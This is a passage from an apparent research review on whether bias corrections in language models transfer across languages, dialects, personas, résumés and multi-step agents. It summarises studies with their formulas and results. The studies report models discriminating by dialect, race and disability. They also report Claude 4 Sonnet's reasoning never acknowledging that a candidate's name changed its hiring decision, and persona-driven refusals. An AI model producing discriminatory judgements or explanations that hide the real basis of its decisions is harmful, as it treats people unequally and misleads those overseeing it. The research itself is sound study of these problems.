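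Results for single countries show the same pattern. Given a Saudi identity and Arabic posts, the untuned Llama 3.1 missed 81 percent of hateful posts. English tuning lowered this to 28 percent, and tuning that included Arabic lowered it to 24 percent. For Cuba and Nicaragua, with posts in Spanish, the English-tuned model still missed about 63 percent. The countries themselves seem to be a larger problem than the language, because the model missed about 66 percent for them when the posts were in English. Piot and colleagues suggest instead that the model did poorly because its tuning contained no Spanish.

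The study doesn't compare the correction with ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the task. The labels are also doubtful. When the researchers checked a sample of posts labeled hateful that the tuned models had missed, they questioned 74 percent of the labels.

### Gendered translations in Google Translate

Google Translate shows what it takes to extend a correction across languages in a widely used product. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English translation has to add a gender. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, reported that the service had translated the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" with "he" and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" with "she". Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, attributed the problem to the service learning from existing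 translations and giving only one translation per query.

The remedy was to show both a feminine and a masculine translation. Google (2018) applied it to single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and to phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. The single words needed only gender labels in a dictionary, but the Turkish sentences required a new three-step process and major changes to the translation system.

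The correction was therefore limited to certain languages and formats. Slator, a translation industry news site, quoted the researcher Eva Vanmassenhove, who pointed out that French and Spanish translations still made "I am a nurse" feminine and "I am a surgeon" masculine. Adjectives also affected the gender. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" came out masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" came out feminine.

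The Turkish method was difficult to extend because its detector for gender-neutral queries needed a lot of training data for each language. The method also failed to offer both feminine and masculine translations for up to 40 percent of the queries that qualified, according to VentureBeat's *Google debuts AI in Google Translate that addresses gender bias*. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, April 2020) announced a redesign that first translates the sentence as usual and then rewrites the result for the other gender, which removes the need for the detector. Google used the redesign to offer both translations from English to Spanish and from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian to English.

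This correction changes what users see, but the translation model underneath may still associate doctors with men. It also treated each query separately, while in a longer text an earlier sentence may already have revealed a person's gender. Offering both versions would then be an over-correction. MultiLingual's *Google Releases Dataset to Address Gender Bias* describes Google's later work on that problem, a collection of translated Wikipedia biographies for training and testing systems that use the surrounding sentences. These announcements describe the service at the time of each release and do not show how it handles gender in 2026.

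## Personas, dialects and indirect signs of a person's group

A model can be used outside the audited context even when the language and the task stay the same, if the text it is given indicates a person's group in a different way. Audits usually name the group or use a first name. In everyday use, a company may instruct a chatbot to answer as a particular kind of person, a user may write in a dialect, and a résumé without a name may still list a college, a hobby or the languages the applicant speaks.

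### Why a correction may not be triggered

A correction can miss these signals when its training pairs vary only names or group words. Such pairs leave out hobbies and dialect, just as swapping only pronouns left out first names in the earlier example.

The model may also learn to be careful only when a text is recognisably about a group. A simplified formula shows the effect:

bias(x) = β · a(x) · (1 − k · e(x))

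Here β is the size of the original bias, a(x) is how strongly the text x evokes the stereotype, e(x) is how clearly the model detects that a group is involved (from 0 to 1), and k is the strength of the correction. The correction closes a share k · e(x) of the gap. Suppose k is 0.9, and e is 1 for a text containing the word "Black" and 0.1 for a text in dialect. The correction then closes 90 percent of the gap for the first text but only 9 percent for the dialect text, a transfer ratio of 0.1, even if both evoke the stereotype equally strongly.

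In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a similar pattern in refusals. They tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Some users stated that they were Black, and others used African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Stating the identity raised the refusal rate, while using the dialect brought it close to zero. Answers to the dialect requests were also less sanitised. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety-trained models react too much to explicit keywords. But refusing to answer is different from judging people unequally. The dialect also appeared only in one invented line that began with "Yo", so the line's informality may explain part of the difference.

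A persona prompt names the group, but as part of an instruction about whom to imitate. A model that has learned to reject the claim that disabled people are worse at maths may still solve equations less well when told to answer as a disabled person.

Most research on these signals examines finished chatbots. Their developers trained them to be helpful and harmless in general, often with human feedback, where people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If a bias remains, the general training missed it, but training against that bias specifically might have a different result. Direct tests of such targeted corrections are rare. There seems to be no published study that trains a model against a bias about named groups and then measures the same bias through personas, dialects or hobbies.

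### Personas

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether a persona changes how well a model solves problems. They told four models to adopt one of 19 identities, such as a physically disabled person or a lifelong Republican, and then answer 24 sets of questions on subjects including maths, law, medicine and programming. They ran each of three wordings of the persona instruction three times. The baseline was a "human" persona, which scored about the same as no persona.

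When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability. But its accuracy was on average 33 percent lower, in relative terms, when it answered questions in the persona of a physically disabled person rather than an able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 question sets. In the persona of a religious person, it lost 69 percent of its accuracy on college chemistry. Its overall accuracy did not drop significantly in the personas of a man, a woman or a Caucasian person.

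Some of the errors were easy to spot because the model declined to answer and cited the persona's supposed limits. These refusals made up 58 percent of the errors for the physically disabled persona, but less than 11 percent for personas defined by race, gender or politics. On college maths questions that it answered under both personas, the model was still 39 percent less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

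One of the instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", so the model was partly doing what the prompt asked. The drop therefore measures the model's assumptions about these people more than its own ability to reason. Those assumptions are still stereotypes, since being religious does not make a person worse at chemistry.

Gupta and colleagues tried to remove the effect with extra instructions, which they tested on two pairs of personas with four question sets per pair. Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human had little or no effect, and the competence instruction widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding relevant expertise to the persona worked much better, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian"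 for history questions. But a developer can only do this if they know the subject in advance, and a general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well.

The problem varied between models. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse on at least one question set with 80 percent of personas. The November version did so with all of them, and GPT-4-Turbo with 42 percent. All of these models are now old. The remedies that failed were prompts, so the results don't show whether training would fail too.

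More recent work leaves that question open. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tested whether personas reduce bias in three models. Persona prompts left the bias in question answering unchanged or made it worse, and they changed the tone of longer texts without consistently narrowing the gaps between groups. The paper leaves training to future research.

The hate-speech experiment by Piot and colleagues comes closest to testing a trained correction. Tuning Llama 3.1 in English more than halved the drop in performance that a national identity caused on English posts. The training included personas from four countries, so the experiment shows that a correction can transfer from some personas to others. It doesn't show whether a correction trained without personas would still work after a company adds one.

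### Covert prejudice against a dialect

A dialect can reveal a speaker's likely background without any mention of race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with a technique from sociolinguistics called the matched guise. In the original version, people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. For language models, the researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAE and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart has "I am" instead of "I be". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives. The association between an adjective x and the dialect is

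association(x) = average of log [p(x | AAE text) / p(x | standard text)]

A positive value means the model links the adjective more strongly to AAE than to standard English. People who speak a dialect may also write about different topics, so the researchers also ran the test on AAE and standard English tweets with unrelated meanings. The results were similar.

The researchers examined twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When a prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained only text in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Tests with garbled text and with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, indicated that a general bias against non-standard language could not adequately explain the results.

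The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see what the feedback changes. Favourability is the average rating of the most strongly associated adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
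|---|---|---|
| Favourability, group named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of stereotypes, group named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of stereotypes, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Favourability rose by 1.27 points when the prompt named the group and by 0.12 points when it contained only the dialect. Neither change for dialect was statistically significant. The two measures diverged because the explicit one improved, while the covert one did not clearly get worse. With only 18 measurements in each comparison, the test could have missed a modest change in either direction. As with the successive OpenAI models in the résumé audit, human feedback may not be the only cause of the changes.

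Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English (AAE), but their output was more prejudiced against its speakers, so poor comprehension of the dialect doesn't explain the bias. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism and train against it because they know about it, but that nobody had taken comparable steps against dialect prejudice.

The preference models used to train chatbots may also be biased. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that preference models agreed with human judgements about 4 percent less often on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and frequently scored the African American texts lower. A developer who trains a chatbot with such a model could therefore reinforce a bias while trying to make the chatbot fairer.

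### A targeted correction for dialect

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, carried out the most direct test of a dialect correction. Using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, they had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the tweets either one at a time or in pairs. The effect size is Cohen's d:

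d = average of (standard score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences

When rating tweets one at a time, all three models rated standard English as moderately more articulate (effect size d between 0.59 and 0.69). The effect was larger in most cases when the models rated the tweets side by side, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by 52 percent. Several other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

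Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet used. In side-by-side ratings, these labels made the bias stronger in two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found more positive stereotypes when a prompt named the group. But Hofmann's explicit prompts asked about African Americans, while Kondapally's named the dialect and also included text written in it. A model could describe African Americans favourably and still mark down a tweet for its grammar.

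To correct the bias, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They used the model's original score for the standard tweet as the correct answer for both tweets in the pair. The training covered only ratings of single tweets, so the side-by-side test was a format not used in training.

The effect size fell on half of the traits for single ratings. For side-by-side ratings, it fell on four (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and rose on the other eight, although the changes were generally smaller. The correction was uneven even in the format used for training, and it did not carry over reliably to the new one. A prompt asking for fair ratings reduced bias in side-by-side ratings and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effect depended on the wording and varied between runs.

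The results for individual traits call for caution because the paper lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved in single ratings and, elsewhere, among those that got worse. Confusion over the sign of d could be the cause, since d is normally positive for traits such as politeness and negative for traits such as rudeness. The same confusion could affect the side-by-side results.

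Another dialect bias is the tendency to continue AAE text in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found it in six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights, and constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered it most strongly. Shifting the models' internal activations along a dialect direction reduced this tendency about twice as well as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and LoRA fine-tuning. The test measures whether a model keeps to a dialect, not what it assumes about the speaker, so a correction for one may not help with the other.

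### Indirect questions

In another line of research, prompts often name the group openly but ask about it indirectly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with tests that GPT-4 passed. On 98 percent of ambiguous BBQ questions, for example, it correctly answered that there was not enough information. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with attributes. A model can't be timed in the same way, so the prompt asks it to write one of two group words next to each item in a list.

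If the groups are a and b, and the stereotype links them to the word lists A and B, the score is

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

where N(a, A) is the number of words from list A that the model assigned to group a. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

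Across eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared, and the larger models tended to have stronger biases. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same mismatch in newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which showed little stereotyping when asked directly but a lot when tested indirectly.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for the cause by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after its developers trained it to be helpful and safe. They wrote 9,232 prompts linking "black" and "white" to pleasant and unpleasant words, guilt and innocence, or weapons and harmless objects. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed with a link, so the ideal rate of biased answers was 0 percent. Indirect prompts asked it to make the pairs, so the ideal rate was 50 percent. This training reduced biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 percent on the direct prompts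 but increased them from 64.1 to 91.4 percent on the indirect ones.

Their explanation is that "black" can mean a colour or a race, and if the model reads it as a colour, nothing activates its training against racial bias. They copied the internal activations for "black" and "white" from the word-association prompts into a new prompt that asked whether the word referred to race or colour. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the safety-trained version leaned towards colour, while the original leaned very slightly towards race.

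This also makes it less certain that the test measures racial bias. Pairing the colour black with "guilty" may reflect how English uses colour words. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5 percent of the time, below the neutral 50 percent. The increase in bias after safety training therefore applies to ambiguous words, not to every indirect test of race. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever people could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers but less useful for predicting how the model would treat an applicant.

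The correction increased the model's attention to race instead of suppressing it, by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 431 examples in which a question used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treated them as races. The table gives the percentage of biased answers before and after training the early layers. The last column gives the share of the gap closed, ignoring the gap's direction.

| Test | Ideal | Before | After | Share closed |
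|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 50 | 97.3 | 42.3 | 0.84 |
| Direct statements | 0 | 61.1 | 11.5 | 0.81 |
| BBQ questions on race | 0 | 46.5 | 26.4 | 0.43 |

None of these tests had the same form as the training examples, so the results are good evidence that a small targeted correction can transfer to other tasks. When the researchers trained all layers, biased answers to direct statements fell to 0.5 percent, but 16.8 percent of responses gave no clear answer, compared with 3.7 percent after early-layer training and 0.7 percent before training. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from evasive answers. Sun and colleagues did not test the corrected model on dialects or résumés, and training it to notice race could do harm in tasks where race should play no role.

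### Résumés without names

Employers often remove names from applications before a model sees them, but other details can still suggest a candidate's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested such details in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote 100 résumés for real jobs in Singapore and added details associated with a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups. A Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a male candidate might build computers as a hobby. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, or 4,000 in total, and kept the qualifications the same across versions.

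Language models could identify the groups almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) for ethnicity was 0.97 with all the details and 0.13 without any of them. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Identifying gender depended more on activities, volunteering and hobbies.

The researchers then ran two hiring tests on 18 models. In one, a model chose between a résumé with added details and the same résumé without them. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers measured how often each group got the top score for a job. The average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups was 6.5 percentage points in the direct choice and 6.3 points in the scoring test. When the models had to explain their decision first, both gaps rose to 7.2 points. The effect of explanations varied from model to model and showed no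 statistically significant consistent direction.

The difference between the highest and lowest of eight rates will be above zero even if the groups differ only by chance. The order of the groups is stronger evidence, because it was moderately to strongly similar across models. Résumés suggesting the candidate was a Chinese man did best on average in both tests, and those suggesting an Indian or Malay candidate tended to do worst.

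Some details may also be relevant to a job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But that can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the order was similar in jobs dominated by men, dominated by women and neutral. In a separate test where only the languages differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models, although no job advertisement explicitly required a language. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details and warn that the gaps are not estimates of discrimination in real hiring.

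A correction that used only pairs of names would have nothing to swap in these résumés. Tan and colleagues did not test a trained correction. Karvonen and Marks tested a correction with colleges as the only sign of race, but it was an edit to the model's activations.

### Whether the measures predict decisions

A model that pairs "black" with "guilty" in a word-association test may never have to make such a choice in actual use. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that simple models of which words occur together show similar associations. These may be regularities of language that have little influence on a decision about a particular person. As its title indicates, letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of these biases but not all. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a follow-up prompt was enough to get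 ChatGPT to point out the bias in its own word associations.

Bai and colleagues anticipated the objection by adding a decision test. In one version, the model wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. Decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than the associations were, and the models declined about 20 percent of the tasks. The association scores predicted the decisions better than older measures based on word representations did. However, the researchers designed the decisions to match the associations, so a link between the two is more likely in this test than in ordinary use.

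A medical follow-up has the same limitation. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) found that 66.4 percent of valid decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group, compared with an expected 50 percent for an unbiased model. In one case, ChatGPT-4o had to assign a positive and a negative judgement about following treatment to two patients, John and Marcus, with no evidence about either. A doctor would rarely ask a model to do this, and a model that treats patients equally when it has their records could still use a stereotype when it has to guess.

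The criminal-justice tests by Hofmann and colleagues are equally artificial. With one short text as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of hypothetical defendants who used AAE and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of AAE users and 22.8 percent of standard English users. These gaps show that dialect can affect a decision when the model has almost no other evidence, but the effect could be much smaller with a full case file.

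Vohra and Ravikiran's null results in hiring, lending and medical triage support the sceptical view, but a test that uses stated groups or names can't rule out an effect of dialect or hobbies. The résumés from Singapore are closer to real use than word lists are, and they showed gaps of about 6 to 7 points, much smaller than GPT-4's one-sided word associations would suggest. A gap of that size could still change who gets an interview when many applicants are nearly equal.

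## Realistic decisions and tool-using agents

A model that screens applicants or plans travel reads far more than one short text, and it may make several choices before anyone sees a result. Either difference could make a bias correction less effective. The clearest evidence so far is about prompt instructions, which nearly eliminated discrimination in short scenarios in 2023 but failed in longer, more realistic ones in 2025.

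### Instructions tested on short scenarios

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a language model to write 70 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. Each description was about a paragraph long, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 questions for Claude 2.0, one of Anthropic's models at the time. For each group, the measure is

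discrimination score = log[p/(1 − p)] for the group − log[p/(1 − p)] for a 60-year-old white man

where p is the probability of a "yes". A score of 1 would raise a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when a name indicated race than when the text stated it.

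Several added instructions reduced these scores. Two of the best told the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should decide as if the profile did not include the personal characteristics. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would move a probability of 50 percent to only 54 percent. To check that the model wasn't giving everyone the same answer, Tamkin and colleagues compared its decisions with and without the instructions. The correlation was about 0.92, so the instructions left most of the model's judgements intact.

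They also rewrote the questions in six styles, including bulleted lists, emotional pleas and sloppy text with typos. The model favored the same groups in each style, although emotional wording made the gaps larger. However, the results for the instructions came from the original style, so the study showed that the bias carried over to new wordings, but not whether the correction did. Tamkin and colleagues warned that résumés, medical records or longer conversations could change their conclusions.

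### The same approach with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks tested that possibility in hiring. They used 111 real information technology résumés and short scenarios in the style of the 2023 study, and changed the names to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions: a brief reminder of the law, the earlier study's longer legal warning, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results average over all four.

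In the simple setting, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In Mistral Small (24 billion weights), the gap rose from 2 to 11 points under the same anti-bias instructions. The commercial models fit the same pattern, with gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's details. These figures are averages across the instructions, and some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points.

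All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and smaller gaps favoured women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the text from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, because it praises people from all backgrounds. They removed that language, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The anti-bias instructions might contribute by making the models overcompensate, but they can't fully explain the gaps, because Claude 2.0 favoured the same groups without such an instruction.

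These results don't show what share of the gap the anti-bias instructions closed. The main comparisons always include such an instruction, so they don't measure the gap with the company details and no instruction. The instructions may have stopped working, or they may have kept removing some bias while the company details added more.

The rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought the gap back even in models that reasoned before answering, and their written reasons did not reveal it. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, and the model never acknowledged this in its reasoning. To check whether a correction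 still works, developers therefore have to compare decisions on résumés that differ only in the name, because the explanations can look neutral whether or not it does.

The experiment tested only instructions, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that targeted training might remove some of these biases. Their résumés came from one field, and the prompts usually had no detailed job description, so the setting was simpler than real recruitment. The newer models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study showed no significant gaps between groups in hiring, though that study used different prompts.

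### What changes over several steps

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, open some of their files, send questions to a few and propose a shortlist. An audit of only the final decision would miss any candidates the agent dropped earlier.

Small gaps can add up. If a candidate has to pass n steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of reaching the end is

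P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical example with four steps, one group of candidates passes each step 90 percent of the time and the other 88 percent. The final rates are 65.6 and 60.0 percent, so a 2-point gap at each step becomes a 5.6-point gap at the end. Suppose a correction removes the gap completely at the first step, which resembles the audit, and has no effect on the other three. The final gap, which is the one that matters to candidates, is then 4.3 points, a reduction of only 24 percent. This example assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps rarely are, and a later check on qualifications could also undo an earlier mistake.

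The agent's context also grows, and by the tenth step it may contain search results, emails and the model's own notes. In the hiring experiment, some text about a company alone was enough to bring a gap back. The model can also make a stereotyped guess in an early note and later treat it as a fact about the candidate.

Many of an agent's choices don't resemble an audit question. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that books a flight with two stops because it assumes the user won't pay for a direct one. A correction triggered only by recognisable questions about groups may not apply to such a task.

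### Stated attitudes and simulated choices

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared models' answers about groups with the choices the models made when playing members of those groups. A model first wrote 100 personas for each gender, racial or political group. It then made one choice as each persona, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood or join a protest against official advice. In the direct test, the model was given a person's choice and had to name the person's most likely group or answer "unknown". Both tests measure the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

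There were twelve cases, one for each combination of three kinds of group and four decisions. The table gives the number of cases with a significant gap and the average gap.

| Model | Direct questions: cases | Average gap | Persona choices: cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0.00 | 9 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.55 |

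With GPT-4o, 99 of the 100 Asian personas followed the advice not to protest, while none of the Black or Native American personas did. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have reduced explicit bias but done little about implicit bias. The direct results do show a large improvement that didn't extend to the persona choices, but GPT-3's low score on those choices is weak evidence that it was fairer. Most of its personas made the same choice whatever their group or situation, so some of the later increase probably reflects better role-playing.

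For the flood scenario, the instructions for writing personas asked the model to describe how likely each person would be to evacuate. When Li and colleagues left out that request, or gave only a name and a group, GPT-4o's race and gender gaps in this scenario were no longer significant. The bias seems to have come largely from the biographies, which the model wrote and then followed. A correction that changed only how the model makes decisions might therefore achieve little, because the stereotype would already be in the biography.

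It's also unclear how far a correction should go. The researchers drew six predictions from studies of real people, including that women evacuate more often than men, and GPT-4o's gaps matched the direction of all six. A simulation for disaster planning may need that difference, so removing it entirely would be an over-correction, though GPT-4o often exaggerated such patterns. A personal assistant, however, should not assume that its user will behave like the average member of a group.

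Alexander and colleagues extended the method to everyday activities with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They took 268 activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time and paired each separately with race, gender and political views, which gave 804 combinations. The model wrote a scenario for each combination, then chose between two reasonable actions while playing 20 personas from each group. The researchers kept the 506 cases with significant gaps between groups. For example, in 20 cases where the choice was between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for White, Black and Asian personas.

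When a scenario produced no significant gap, the model could write up to three replacements, so the 506 cases can't show how often bias would affect an ordinary task. Even if no real differences existed, four attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce about 150 cases from 804 combinations. The search found far more than that, so chance is a poor explanation for most of them.

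The 500 people who judged which cases deserved review sometimes accepted a gap because it matched their expectations. When female personas were more likely to set off a siren on meeting a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful and another found it realistic. A developer who corrects only the gaps that such reviewers flag could leave familiar stereotypes in place.

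### Advice in different languages

Language can change an agent's recommendations even when the options are the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, asked three models to advise on universities, travel and relocation in six languages. The model compared three options at a time and scored each out of 10. For each country, the bias measure is

local-language bias = mean score in the country's own language − mean score across all languages

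The table gives the results for universities, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Country | GPT-3.5: no reasoning | Reasoning | GPT-4: no reasoning | Reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: no reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Japan | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
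| South Korea | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

With reasoning, GPT-4 rated American universities almost the same in English as in other languages, but it gave Chinese universities about half a point more in Chinese. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to align models have helped mainly in English. That would mean the corrections transferred poorly across languages, but the study compares finished models and doesn't isolate the effect of any correction. Reasoning reduced GPT-4's bias for Japan and increased it for South Korea, so it wasn't a reliable fix here either.

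Some of the difference may also be reasonable. A student who asks in Chinese probably speaks Chinese and could study at Tsinghua University without learning another language. The prompt didn't mention the student's languages, so the models may have used the language of the question as a clue. Although the title describes the setting as agentic, the models gave advice in a single response and took no action.

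### Hiring, lending and medical triage

As Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI-powered screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Audits of the type of model behind such software can't settle the case, because the product may combine a model with other rules and data.

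*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage with prompts that increasingly resembled an agent's work. The model decided directly, reasoned first, imagined a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could request more information. Three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions in all. Each profile appeared with names suggesting six combinations of race and gender.

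Their first draft reported a substantial bias that turned out to be a statistical error. They had compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The highest of six scores minus the lowest is larger on average than the difference between two scores, even when the groups differ only by chance. If R_k is the range of k scores with normally distributed noise, then

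E[R₆] / E[R₂] = 2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

Their measured ratio was about 2.4, almost exactly what chance would produce. The persona studies avoid this error by simulating the spread expected with the same number of groups and no bias.

The corrected analysis covered 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, and found significant differences between groups in four, all in hiring. In all four, candidates with names suggesting White men scored lowest, but only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. Gaps this small could still affect decisions. In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0 percent of candidates with White men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names. The ratio of those rates, 0.77, is below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign, but it comes from just 24 invented profiles.

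Bias didn't rise steadily as the prompts became more agent-like, but Morla and colleagues caution that the study was too small to rule out an increase. A bigger limitation is that every decision came from a single model call. The model received no further information even when it requested some, so it had no tool results to misread or earlier actions to build on.

*MortarBench* (2026) tests for bias in a mortgage lending task by adding deposits to an applicant's bank statement and asking the model which ones could be of foreign origin. On average, models picked out a company's deposits 64.9 percentage points more often when its name was in a language other than English. For Google's Gemini, the average difference was 88.0 points, but placing the model in an agent framework reduced it to 60.0, so agent structure can reduce a bias as well as add to it. A foreign-language company name may be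 some evidence that a payment came from abroad, but the models also treated deposits from people with non-English names as more foreign, and many such people live in the same country as the applicant.

### Several agents in sequence

Developers also connect agents so that one works from another's output. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) turned Tamkin and colleagues' 70 scenarios into choices between three people who differed in age, gender and race, because current models nearly always answer "yes" to the original questions, whoever the person is. The first of four agents divided a probability of 1 among the three people and explained its choice. Each later agent read all the earlier explanations and gave its own probabilities.

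The researchers measured how unequal the probabilities were with the Gini coefficient. For three options in ascending order, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃, their formula reduces to

G = p₃ − p₁

G is 0 when all three values are equal and 1 when one person gets everything. If the first agent gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a later one gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, G rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Average G rose along the chain in all eight models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Giving the agents different professions or tasks did not stop the overall increase, although an agent told to reflect on the earlier answers temporarily reduced G in some models.

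G can rise without prejudice growing. The prompt asks for a preference, and an agent that reads several arguments for the same person may become more certain. The first agent might also have favoured an option because of its position in the list. But the study reports systematic preferences for younger people, women and Black people, which growing certainty about random choices wouldn't produce. If a correction leaves a slight preference in the first agent, later agents may enlarge it, and an audit of a single agent would not reveal this.

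### The missing test of a trained correction

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model against a social bias and then measured the same bias while the model worked as an agent. The closest work concerns other biases. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studies forecasts that give too much weight to recent events. Instructions left this bias largely intact, but LoRA fine-tuning on statistically correct forecasts substantially reduced it, including on data outside the training set. The paper presents this as preparation for financial agents, but its results cover only the forecasts. *BiasBusters* (2025) measures and reduces agents' bias in choosing between tools, which is unrelated to how they treat people.

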